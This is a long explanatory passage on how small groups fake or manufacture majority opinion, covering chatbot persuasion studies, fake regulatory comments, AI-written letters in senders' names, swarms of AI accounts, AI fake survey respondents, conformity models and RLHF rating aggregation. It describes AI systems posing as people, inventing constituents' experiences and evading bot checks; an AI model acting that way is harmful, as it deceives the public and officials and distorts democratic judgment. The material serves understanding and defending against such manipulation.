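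A chatbot would have to talk to a large share of the public to overturn a lopsided majority. Suppose 35% of the public support a policy and 65% oppose it. If the chatbot converts 48% of the opponents it talks to and no supporter changes sides, it would have to talk to about 31 opponents for every 100 people in the population to bring support to 50%. In a country of 50 million adults, that is nearly 16 million opponents, each spending about a quarter of an hour on the subject. This estimate is optimistic, because some of the 48% might have changed their answer when asked again without any persuasion.

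Much of the effect also disappears. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again five to ten months after their policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. If the campaign that moved support from 47% to 50% lost the same share of its effect as the AI did in the policy conversations, support would fall back to about 47.4%. A vote or poll held at the peak would record a gain that mostly disappeared within months.

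The surviving effect is evidence that participants weren't only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because then nothing should have remained months later. It also raises the possibility that repeated conversations could maintain a shift that a single conversation can't. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, without being recruited by a campaign, but nobody has yet shown how years of such conversations affect opinion.

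In the policy experiments, there was also no opposing campaign to answer the chatbot. A public campaign would face opponents, some with equally good chatbots, and the results from late in general elections suggest that little of the effect may remain once voters have heard both sides. But two campaigns that rent the same model depend on the company that supplies it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier could favour one side by deciding which positions its model will argue for, and equal access to the model wouldn't prevent this.

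A group that can't hold millions of conversations may find it easier to make its view look popular, perhaps by running many AI accounts that pose as ordinary people.

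## Faking the appearance of majority support

A small group can make its view look more popular than it is by repeating it, by winning over a few people with many friends, or by speaking under many names. The group can do this without changing anyone's own view of the issue, because it only has to change what people believe others think, or what a record such as a file of public comments contains.

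### One voice heard several times

People who hear an opinion three times may conclude that it is common, even if the same person said it each time. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues tested this in six experiments with students, reported in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007). In the first, 177 students read comments favouring the preservation of open land, supposedly from a discussion among five New Jersey homeowners. Some read one comment by a man called Jim, some read three by Jim, and some read the same three under three different names. They then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported preservation. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three from Jim, and 72% after three from different people.

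Jim's repetition therefore had about 60% of the effect of agreement among three people (9 points against 15). Weaver and colleagues write that, on average across their experiments, one person's repeated opinion had 90% of the influence of three people's. That higher figure seems to compare the estimates themselves rather than the increases. By the same measure, a single comment from Jim already had 79% of the influence of three people.

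The students might have reasoned that Jim wouldn't keep repeating himself unless others agreed. To rule this out, the researchers showed 305 students an email from a member of an invented Belgian party. Some saw three identical copies on the page, as if the email software had malfunctioned. The copies raised the average estimate of support within the party from 38% to 44%, and the effect remained among students who knew they had read one person's message three times. The researchers think this happens because repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign that many others share it.

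Another experiment compared the invented party with one the students knew. In both cases, a party member urged the party to moderate its position on abortion.

| Party | Estimated support after one comment | After three comments by the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Invented Belgian party | 43% | 63% |
| US Republican Party | 43% | 39% |

The small drop for the Republicans could easily be chance. Students apparently used what they already knew about Republicans to discount the repetition, but they may not keep doing so over time. Princeton students generally opposed adding professional schools such as a law school. Three comments from one supporter did not change estimates of student opinion given right away. When students first spent five minutes reading an unrelated article, the three comments raised their estimates from 3.6 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

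The participants were all students reading short texts, and nobody followed them for more than a few minutes. The results suggest that repetition is most useful to a small group when an issue is new and people don't yet know where others stand.

### Well-connected supporters

Suppose ten people judge public opinion only by their friends. Ann and Ben are friends with all of the other eight, who have no other friends. If only Ann and Ben support a proposal, each of the other eight sees unanimous support for a view held by 20% of the group. If the only two supporters are among the eight instead, Ann and Ben each see two supporters among their friends and everyone else sees none, so nobody sees a majority in favour.

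Lerman, Yan and Wu named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015) and traced it to the "friendship paradox", the fact that most people have fewer friends than their friends do. Someone with many friends appears in many people's circles, so her opinion is counted again in each one.

A minority view can look like the majority view to more people when its supporters have more friends. Suppose 20% of a large population support a proposal, and everyone else has five friends. If the supporters also have five friends each, a non-supporter has about a 6% chance that most of her friends are supporters. If the supporters have 20 friends each, they make up half of people's friends on average (0.2 × 20 = 0.8 × 5), and her chance rises to 50%. These figures assume that people choose friends regardless of their views. In practice, supporters often befriend one another, so fewer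 non-supporters would get a false impression.

In simulated networks of 10,000 people, Lerman and colleagues found that an opinion held by only 5% could look like the majority view among their contacts to 60% to 80% of people. In a real network of political blogs that linked to one another, an opinion held by 20% could look like the majority view to 60% to 70% of the blogs. The effect was weaker among users of the news-sharing site Digg and among physicists who had written papers together. It was strongest where well-connected members were linked mostly to poorly connected ones.

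The links in those networks were real, but the researchers assigned the opinions to well-connected members. The same is true of an example in *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024), where 8 of a karate club's 34 members hold an unpopular belief and 24 of the other 26 see it in at least half of their friends. Such examples show that an illusion is possible, but not how often it occurs. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) proves that if opinions are scattered at random, the chance that most people are under an illusion tends to zero as certain kinds of network grow. A small group therefore can't count on the network alone to create the illusion, and has to win over the well-connected people.

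Choosing the best people to recruit is a hard problem in theory. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) describes proofs that even deciding whether a network could put a given share of its members under the illusion is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large network. This is more of an obstacle for someone trying to certify that a network is safe than for a campaign, which can approach the people with the most followers.

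Ann and Ben may be sincere, and a campaign can recruit them without lying to anyone, whereas using false identities requires deception. A published poll could also correct the impression Ann and Ben give.

### Comments in other people's names

Astroturfing is organised activity disguised as spontaneous support from ordinary people. It is named after a brand of artificial grass, in contrast to real "grassroots" support. In the 2017 net neutrality dispute, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry's part in the deception came about through subcontracting.

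The industry ran a $4.2 million campaign through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T and Comcast, according to Common Dreams (2021). The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers, which were supposed to attract people with gift cards and prize draws and invite them to support the repeal. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* mentions an e-book of chicken recipes among the rewards. Nearly all of the companies made up responses instead of collecting them. The campaign paid roughly 50 cents for each of the approximately 8.5 million fake responses.

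The New York Attorney General's report opens with a comment submitted under the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier, according to beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021). Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, but investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. If the companies didn't know, they were also misled about how many people agreed with them.

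Investigators needed tens of thousands of internal emails, along with bank records and invoices, to establish this, according to the Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General*. The report came out in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for the repeal.

The comments may not have affected that vote. The FCC's chairman already favoured repeal, and US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). Agencies are supposed to respond to the arguments, so a million copies of one argument should count for no more than a single copy. But a large number of comments can give officials political cover for a decision they already want to make, and the Attorney General's investigators concluded that many of the fake comments had done this.

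Marcum and Paine count 19.8 million published comments on the US government's main comment website, covering more than 62,000 sets of proposed rules. The FCC, which doesn't use that website, received more than that on one proposal. Marcum and Paine also report that until recently, anyone could raise the total shown on the main website's public counter to any value they liked.

### Letters that real people may have sent

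In June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area rejected rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 opposing this one through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, the agency's cybersecurity team asked a small number of the named senders whether they had written the comments. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about them.

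Three out of five is very weak evidence. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who hadn't written could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People also chose whether to reply, and those surprised by the question may have been more likely to. The agency said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that the three had forgotten, and said that the campaign hadn't used AI to write the letters, although other campaigns were now using the tool.

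Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air regulator, later called the comments fake in a Los Angeles Times opinion article without mentioning these doubts. She had better evidence about a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents denied sending emails that carried their names.

Suppose all 20,000 letters were genuine. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, so about 4% of them wrote. The letters would show that the campaign could find 20,000 people willing to act, which elected officials may reasonably want to know, but not what the other 96% thought. It isn't suspicious for thousands of letters to use the same words, because real people have long signed form letters and may agree with every word.

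Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The consultant who ran the campaign pointed out that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules, so it is unclear what the board would have done without the emails.

A campaign in 2026 used AI to write letters for people to send under their own names. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians about Paramount's planned takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was suing to block. The group's website offered to turn visitors' comments into personal letters to Bonta. Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposes the merger, typed 14 words thanking him for working to block it. She writes in The Contrarian that the software drafted a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition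 and described a painful memory of struggling to find work, which she had never mentioned.

Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group and founded the company that makes the software, says it helps people tell their real stories. The site lets senders read the letter before sending it. Kelly says the campaign is independent of Paramount but wouldn't say who pays for it. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) reports that the group denies receiving money directly from Paramount.

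Antell opposes the merger and ran only one test, which doesn't show how many people sent letters or how many did so without reading them. Someone who reads the draft and sends it anyway has presumably accepted what it says. But if many people press Send without reading, Bonta will receive letters from real constituents describing experiences they never had and opinions they may not hold.

### Government posts in China

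An operator with many identities can also use them to change the subject. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyses leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people in south-eastern China. The emails contained 43,757 posts that workers had written while posing as ordinary citizens and had reported to the office as completed assignments.

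Nearly all the posts in Zhanggong came from government offices, and the researchers found no sign of extra pay. About 80% of the posts cheered for China, its heroes or other symbols of the government, and in a random sample of 200, none argued with critics. Journalists and scholars had long believed that the government paid freelancers 50 cents a post to argue with its critics. The Zhanggong posts came in bursts, often around events that could lead to protests. On the day of riots in the Xinjiang region, for example, the office reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

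The researchers infer that the posts were meant to distract. Distraction is a form of agenda control, because a wave of cheerful posts gives people something else to discuss and may make them think that few others are angry. The researchers estimate that the government produces 448 million such posts a year, but they extrapolated that figure from one district, and it doesn't measure how many people saw or believed the posts. Among posts whose site was identified in the leaked emails, more than half were on government websites.

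### Swarms of AI accounts

A person had to write each of the Zhanggong posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, that AI could remove this limit. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of these accounts and place them in communities with opposing politics, making a view seem popular across party lines.

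Schroeder and colleagues' warnings about swarms are projections. Their article cites deepfakes and invented news outlets in recent elections, but no measurement of a swarm's effect on public opinion. They make their warnings conditional on how platforms and advertisers respond, and note that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on trusted news outlets.

They also describe an earlier operation that apparently achieved little. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. An operation that rarely reaches the other 99% has little chance of changing a majority's mind. However, a study of people's own opinions could miss a change in what they thought other people believed.

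Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were expensive, slow and unable to test many messages, and that AI can overcome these limits. This is plausible for the cost of producing posts, but a million posts can still go unread if nobody follows the accounts and the platform ranks them low. The more worrying possibility is that AI accounts will become engaging enough to attract real followers, which would give them the well-connected positions that the majority illusion requires.

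### Fake survey respondents

Officials who distrust public comments can commission a poll, but someone could fake the responses to that too. Many polls recruit volunteers online and pay them small sums. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that answered such surveys as a series of invented people, each giving answers consistent with their age, education and background. It passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, costing about five cents each, would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election.

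The number is so small because the race was close. If a poll of 1,000 people splits 505 to 495, adding 11 fakes reverses the result. If it splits 650 to 350, the operator needs 301 fakes, which would make up nearly a quarter of the enlarged sample and be much harder to hide. Westwood showed that fakes can get through, but didn't show how many real polls contain them. A poll that picks addresses at random and invites people by post is much harder to infiltrate, because the operator can't sign fakes up for it.

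### Catching false identities

Platforms usually look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, for example by posting the same text within minutes of each other. This works well against copied messages. After the Attorney General's report, Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had detected the net neutrality scheme because it was relatively crude. Two years earlier, a Harvard student had sent close to 1,000 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a US government consultation on Medicaid. When he later asked people to tell such comments from human ones, they did no better than chance.

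A strict detector of coordination will also flag some real activists, because they post in bursts and share slogans, and a careful operator can train a swarm to imitate them. Ordinary users' suspicions are unreliable too. In China, 65% of the posts that users accused of being government fakes argued with or taunted foreign countries, which the government's actual fake posts hardly ever did.

A more direct check is to ask the named senders whether they sent the comments. For a docket of 20,000 comments, about 400 replies from a random sample would show the share of false ones to within 5 percentage points, if people who replied were typical of those who didn't. But few people reply to such messages, and some forget what they sent. An agency could avoid much of this problem by emailing a confirmation link as soon as each comment arrives, although an operator who controls the email addresses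 could click the links. A sender check also wouldn't catch letters like those in the Paramount campaign, because the named senders did press Send.

Proof of personhood would give each person one credential that lets them post or comment without revealing who they are, which would stop an operator from inventing thousands of people. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising defences, but they warn that millions of people lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. A system that leaked names could also endanger dissidents, who depend on anonymity.

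Even a perfect credential wouldn't stop real people from posting words that a campaign wrote for them. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda" when AI writes each participant a different message in a suitable style. One product, LogiVote, writes individual comments for supporters to post on their own accounts, and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Every account is real and no two messages match, so neither bot detection nor a search for duplicates will find the campaign. The article is conceptual and doesn't measure how much such campaigns change people's beliefs.

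It is also debatable whether this is wrong. The participants may agree with every message and want help putting it into words, like people who sign form letters. But readers don't know that one organiser is behind all the messages. Kunst and colleagues therefore propose regulating the organisers like political action committees, the US groups that must disclose their political fundraising and spending. With disclosure, a regulator would know who had arranged 20,000 letters, but would still need to survey a random sample of residents to find out what most of them think.

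## How a perceived majority becomes a real one

People who mistakenly believe that most others hold a view may start to repeat it, act on it or adopt it. They may take the apparent majority as evidence that the view is right, like a tourist who picks the busier of two restaurants. They may want to avoid disapproval, like someone who keeps quiet about politics at a family dinner. Or they may need to coordinate, like someone who joins the messaging service her friends already use.

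The kind of majority that results depends on why people follow the perceived one. If they take the majority's view as evidence, their private opinions change and the majority becomes real. If they fear disapproval, only their stated opinions change, and a secret ballot would reveal the difference. If they want to coordinate, they may go along with the majority without changing their minds. For example, people may think another messaging service is better but won't switch until they expect their friends to switch too.

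### Disagreeing with a whole room

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, chose a task with an obvious answer. Groups of male students looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines matched it. All but one were working for the experimenter. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others unanimously chose a line that was at least three-quarters of an inch too long or too short. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

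The 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those rounds, compared with 0.7% for students who judged the lines alone. Individual results varied widely. Twenty-nine participants never made a mistake, while 35 made at least eight, including six who were wrong all 12 times.

Fear of standing out seems to explain much of this. In variations on the experiment, participants made far fewer mistakes when they wrote their answers privately, and about a quarter as many when one other person gave the right answer. A small group that relies on this pressure therefore needs near-unanimity, which is easier to arrange in a room or a comment thread than in a country.

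Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. The rate fell to 25% among students who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also asked five political questions, and the rest of the group answered yes in front of some participants and no in front of others. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the group said they should not. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

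That figure compares a group pushing one way with a group pushing the other. If both pushes were equally strong, each would shift answers by about 19 points, which is still enough to reverse many majorities. But the students answered aloud, so the experiment measured stated opinion. Franzen and Mader add that the students may rarely have thought about these questions and might resist more on subjects closer to their identity.

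### Silence and false agreement

Few people face a room like Asch's. They usually pick up an impression of what others think from the news and conversation, and they can avoid trouble by saying nothing. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in 1974 that this can produce a "spiral of silence". *Examining the spiral of silence in offline and online expression* explains that when one opinion dominates public discussion, people who disagree begin to feel outnumbered, and some stop speaking for fear of isolation. The opinion then looks even more popular, which silences more people, until only a few "hardcore" dissenters keep talking.

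*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies, which had more than 27,000 participants in total. The correlation between thinking that others agree and expressing a political opinion was only .10, and it was no weaker online. It rose to .34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they experienced directly.

For example, suppose that half of a population feels outnumbered and that half of the whole population speaks out. A correlation of .10 then means that 55% of those who feel supported speak out, compared with 45% of those who feel outnumbered. With a correlation of .34, the figures are 67% and 33%.

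Now suppose that 60 people in 100 oppose a proposal, but a campaign has convinced everybody that most people support it. If people speak at these rates, the conversation sounds like this:

| Correlation | Supporters who speak (out of 40) | Opponents who speak (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 22 | 27 |
| .34 | 27 | 20 |

With the weaker effect, people still hear more opponents than supporters and may notice that the campaign was wrong about which side is larger, but with the stronger effect they hear more supporters, which reinforces the false impression. The spiral is therefore most dangerous among people who know one another, although that may also be where it is hardest for an outside campaign to start one.

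A correlation doesn't show that feeling outnumbered causes silence, since talkative people may assume that others agree with them. *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence* provides somewhat better evidence because it looked at change over time, which few earlier studies had done. It used three rounds of interviews about unemployment to compare changes in how people saw the climate of opinion with changes in their willingness to speak, and found the pattern that the theory predicts.

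A spiral of silence can also quiet the real majority. *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers* uses a computer simulation in which people learn from others' reactions whether it is safe to speak. If members of a minority interact mostly with one another, they receive approval and keep talking. Members of the majority hear objections more often than support and learn to stay silent.

Some people go further than silence and, under social pressure, publicly express preferences they don't hold. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. It can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran used these ideas to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989. In a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin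 Wall opened, 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran also explained how a false majority can become sincere. People who hide a view also keep quiet about the facts and arguments that support it, so younger people may never hear them. If Zaller is right about how people answer surveys, those younger people will have only one side's reasons to draw on when asked their opinion. By then even a secret ballot would show majority support for the official view.

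### A chain reaction

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on a few people. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they will. Suppose 90 people privately support a change and have thresholds of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 99. Nobody speaks, because even the boldest is waiting for ten others.

A campaign now plants ten voices, the fewest that would get anyone else to speak. The person with a threshold of 10 joins them, which makes 11 voices, enough for the person with a threshold of 11, and so on until all 100 are speaking.

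However, the loss of one person can stop the chain. If the person with a threshold of 40 moves away, the ten planted voices still bring in the 30 people with thresholds from 10 to 39. That makes 40 voices, but the next person needs 41, so the chain stops.

| Planted voices | Real people | Total speaking at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | All 90 | 9 |
| 10 | All 90 | 100 |
| 10 | All except the one with threshold 40 | 40 |
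| 11 | All except the one with threshold 40 | 100 |

Two nearly identical populations can therefore behave very differently, and a survey of private opinion would hardly distinguish them. So a campaign can't easily predict whether ten voices will be enough.

If the campaign withdraws its ten voices after everyone has spoken, the chain can run backwards. Each of the 90 real speakers now hears only 89 others, so the ten people with thresholds of 90 or more fall silent. That leaves 80, each of whom hears 79 others, and ten more drop out. Eventually nobody speaks. The planted voices would have a lasting effect only if people had changed in the meantime, perhaps by learning how many of their neighbours sincerely agreed with them.

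In the model, everyone can count all the voices, and thresholds stay fixed. Real people see only part of the crowd and are more likely to follow a friend than a stranger.

### Who has the most influence on a consensus

Thresholds describe when people speak. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of how their opinions change, in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's.

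Suppose three people, A, B and C, are discussing how much to spend on a project. A gives 80% of the weight to her own opinion and 10% each to B's and C's. B and C each give 50% to A's opinion and 50% to their own. A starts at 70, and B and C start at 0.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 56 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 51.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Eventually | 50 | 50 | 50 |

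Two of the three people wanted to spend nothing, but all three end up sincerely wanting to spend 50. That is 5/7 of A's original figure, because A has 5/7 of the influence on the final consensus and B and C have 1/7 each.

These shares give a combination of the three opinions that averaging leaves unchanged. If A's share is *a* and the other two have *b* each, then *b* must equal 0.1*a* + 0.5*b*, because B's current opinion enters the next round through A, who gives it a weight of 0.1, and through B, who gives it 0.5. So *b* is a fifth of *a*. Since the shares add up to 1, *a* is 5/7 and *b* is 1/7. In every row of the table, 5/7 of A's opinion plus 1/7 of each of the other two opinions equals 50, apart from rounding.

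Adding more people doesn't necessarily reduce A's influence. If a million people each give half their weight to A and half to themselves, and A divides 20% of her weight among them, her share is still 5/7. In "Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds" (2010), the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied such groups when each person starts with an independent estimate that contains some error. They showed that as the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if the most influential person's share shrinks towards zero, because the errors then cancel out. If A keeps 5/7, most of her error survives however many people join.

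A question of values may have no true answer for the consensus to get wrong, but the model still shows whose starting opinion the consensus reflects. It also shows the advantage of never listening to others. If A gave all the weight to her own opinion, B and C would eventually agree with her completely, even if they each gave her only 1% of their weight, though this would take much longer. A planted account that never changes its position has the same advantage, unless another account holds just as firmly to an opposing one.

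People in the model don't notice that they are hearing A's opinion again when B repeats it. This is a strong assumption, but the experiments suggest that it is partly right, since one person could make an opinion seem common by repeating it.

### Tipping points in coordination games

Granovetter's and DeGroot's models don't specify how large a determined minority has to be in practice to shift a group. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in "Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention" (2018). They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of players named a person in a photograph and earned money if they chose the same name. After a group had settled on a name, members secretly working with the researchers began to insist on a different one.

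Most of the group switched to the new name when these members made up at least 25% of it, but the old name stayed in use when they made up less. In one case, a single extra person seems to have made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues expected the 25% threshold to vary with the setting, for example with how far back people remember. Their players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they earned nothing by sticking with a name that their partners had dropped. On a question such as abortion, people care about the answer itself and don't need everyone they meet to share it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about customs that people follow because others do, such as a greeting or a polite term for a group, than about moral opinions.

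A minority may also gain an advantage from who can see whom. Suppose that ten people are about to vote, five for plan A and five for plan B. Each sees her own intention and those of four others, and everyone appears on the same number of screens. It is possible to arrange the screens like this:

| Number of people | Support for A on their screens | Support for B on their screens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
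| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

Eight of the ten, including three of B's supporters, see a majority for A. Most of B's advantage is wasted on the two remaining B supporters, who weren't going to change sides. If the three switch to what looks like the winning side, A wins eight to two.

Alexander Stewart and colleagues call this "information gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to waste the other party's votes. They tested it in 2019 with 2,520 people. Players were split into two equal parties and earned most if their party won by a large margin, but they preferred losing to a deadlock. As predicted, the researchers could shift results towards one party by choosing whose voting intentions each player could see. A few well-placed players who never changed their votes could do the same. When both parties had such an arrangement, the group tended to end in deadlock.

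This game involved more conflict than choosing a name, but the players still had a financial reason to join the winning side, which most voters don't have. The result should apply better to a legislature or a party meeting, where members give up their first choice to avoid ending with nothing.

### Groups that include AI agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used another coordination game to study what happens when AI agents make up part of an apparent majority. Each group had 24 players, who met in random pairs for 40 rounds. In each round, both players wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape, and they earned more when their sentences had similar meanings.

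| AI agents among the 24 players | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8% higher |
| 8 | 23% lower |
| 12 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 | Slightly higher |

When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the people and helped them agree, but when agents were the majority, the people adapted to them. The group with three agents settled on descriptions involving a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents listed triangles and squares. People in the latter group were also less satisfied with the description they had helped establish.

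There was apparently only one group for each number of agents, and the group with 18 agents had just six people, so the results could partly reflect who happened to take part. The players all came from universities in China and had to write in English, which may have made them more willing to copy a fluent partner. Like Centola's players, they also had little reason to care which description won.

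In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed a factual question and a value question in a chat with three AI agents. On the factual question, participants changed their opinions faster and further when all three agents opposed them than when only one did. On the value question, the changes were smaller and less consistent. This is consistent with people treating agreement among the agents mainly as evidence. Some participants thought the agents were acting together, and became more attached to their original opinions.

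*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that moral judgments did shift. The 165 participants considered dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some answered on a video call with six actors, after hearing four of them give the same unusual answer. Others heard a single synthetic voice, actually a set of recordings, that they believed was an AI. The voice influenced people about as much as the actors did when it gave a short reason for each answer, and clearly less when it gave none.

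The actors gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people were following the AI or its argument. One person giving the same reasons might have had as much influence. The researchers work for Sberbank, a Russian bank that also develops AI.

An AI can also pose as another member of the audience. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan talk to a chatbot that promoted healthy eating. For some, a second chatbot joined the conversation as a fellow listener. After a friendly introductory chat, attitudes improved by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when this listener was persuaded than when it stayed unconvinced. But attitudes did not improve significantly more with a persuaded listener than with no second chatbot. More clearly, an unconvinced listener made people harder to persuade, much as a single ally helped Asch's participants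 resist the majority.

These experiments are small and measure effects within minutes. They may also underestimate what hidden agents could do. In most of Chen and colleagues' groups, people were less willing to adopt a description they thought came from an AI. Accounts that pass as human would avoid this resistance.

### Telling people what others really think

If a false majority works by misleading people about what others think, publishing what people actually think should weaken it. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in "Misperceived Social Norms" (2020), with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed.

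The researchers told a random half of them the true figure for their own session. Each man could then choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who hadn't. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives, and 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The difference in how many wives had such a job was too small to distinguish from chance.

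Correcting a mistake of this kind doesn't always favour tolerant views. Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin ran an experiment just before the 2016 US election, in states where Donald Trump was very popular. People who learned that he was certain to win their state became more willing to support an anti-immigrant organisation when others could find out, but their willingness to do so in private hardly changed. The information apparently made them less afraid of disapproval but didn't change their views.

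Correcting misperceptions of public opinion on climate change did little in the 11 countries covered by *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, although it had looked promising. Travelwest's *Pluralistic ignorance and climate change* describes studies in which people who wrongly thought that others didn't share their concern avoided raising the subject because they expected to seem less competent. In the 11-country study, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believed that human activity was changing the climate, by about 8 percentage points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. Giving them the true figure had almost no effect on their beliefs or actions, apart from a possible slight increase in willingness to speak.

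The results probably differ because different things were holding people back. The men in Riyadh already wanted something they thought their neighbours would condemn, and the researchers gave them an immediate way to act on it. Someone who doubts that humans are changing the climate, or who can't afford a new heating system, has other reasons for not acting, which a survey result doesn't address. The men in Riyadh also learned what others in the same room thought, and those opinions matter more to their reputation than a national average.

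Corrections depend on trust in whoever supplies the figure. An organiser could present the result of a slanted poll as true public opinion, and people could not easily tell this from an honest correction. The figure in Riyadh was credible partly because it came from anonymous answers the men had just given.

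## How models learn from human ratings, and how a few raters can tilt the result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot on raters' preferences, works somewhat like an election. The raters vote, the developer draws up the ballot, and a formula combines the votes, though few people think of it as a voting rule.

### From a prompt to a trained chatbot

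RLHF starts with a model that can already write fluently, and has five steps:

1. The developer chooses prompts, either by writing them or by picking from what users have typed.
2. The model generates responses to each prompt. The developer decides which version of the model to use and how varied the responses should be. In the usual arrangement, which *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes, both responses in a comparison come from the same starting model.
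3. Raters say which response they prefer. The developer recruits them, writes their instructions and decides whose ratings to discard.
4. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It usually pools all the ratings without recording who gave them.
5. The developer trains the chatbot towards responses that get a high score from the reward model, and decides how hard to push.

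The raters therefore control only the choice in step 3, between responses that someone else gave them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) found that developers make the other decisions in very different ways and often don't explain them.

In step 4, most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the scores of responses A and B, and exp(*r*) means 2.718 to the power of *r*. If the scores are equal, raters are predicted to choose A half the time. If A leads by one point, the prediction is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions best fit the recorded choices. Each response gets a single score, as if all the raters wanted the same thing. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes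 that the same assumption is common in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model.

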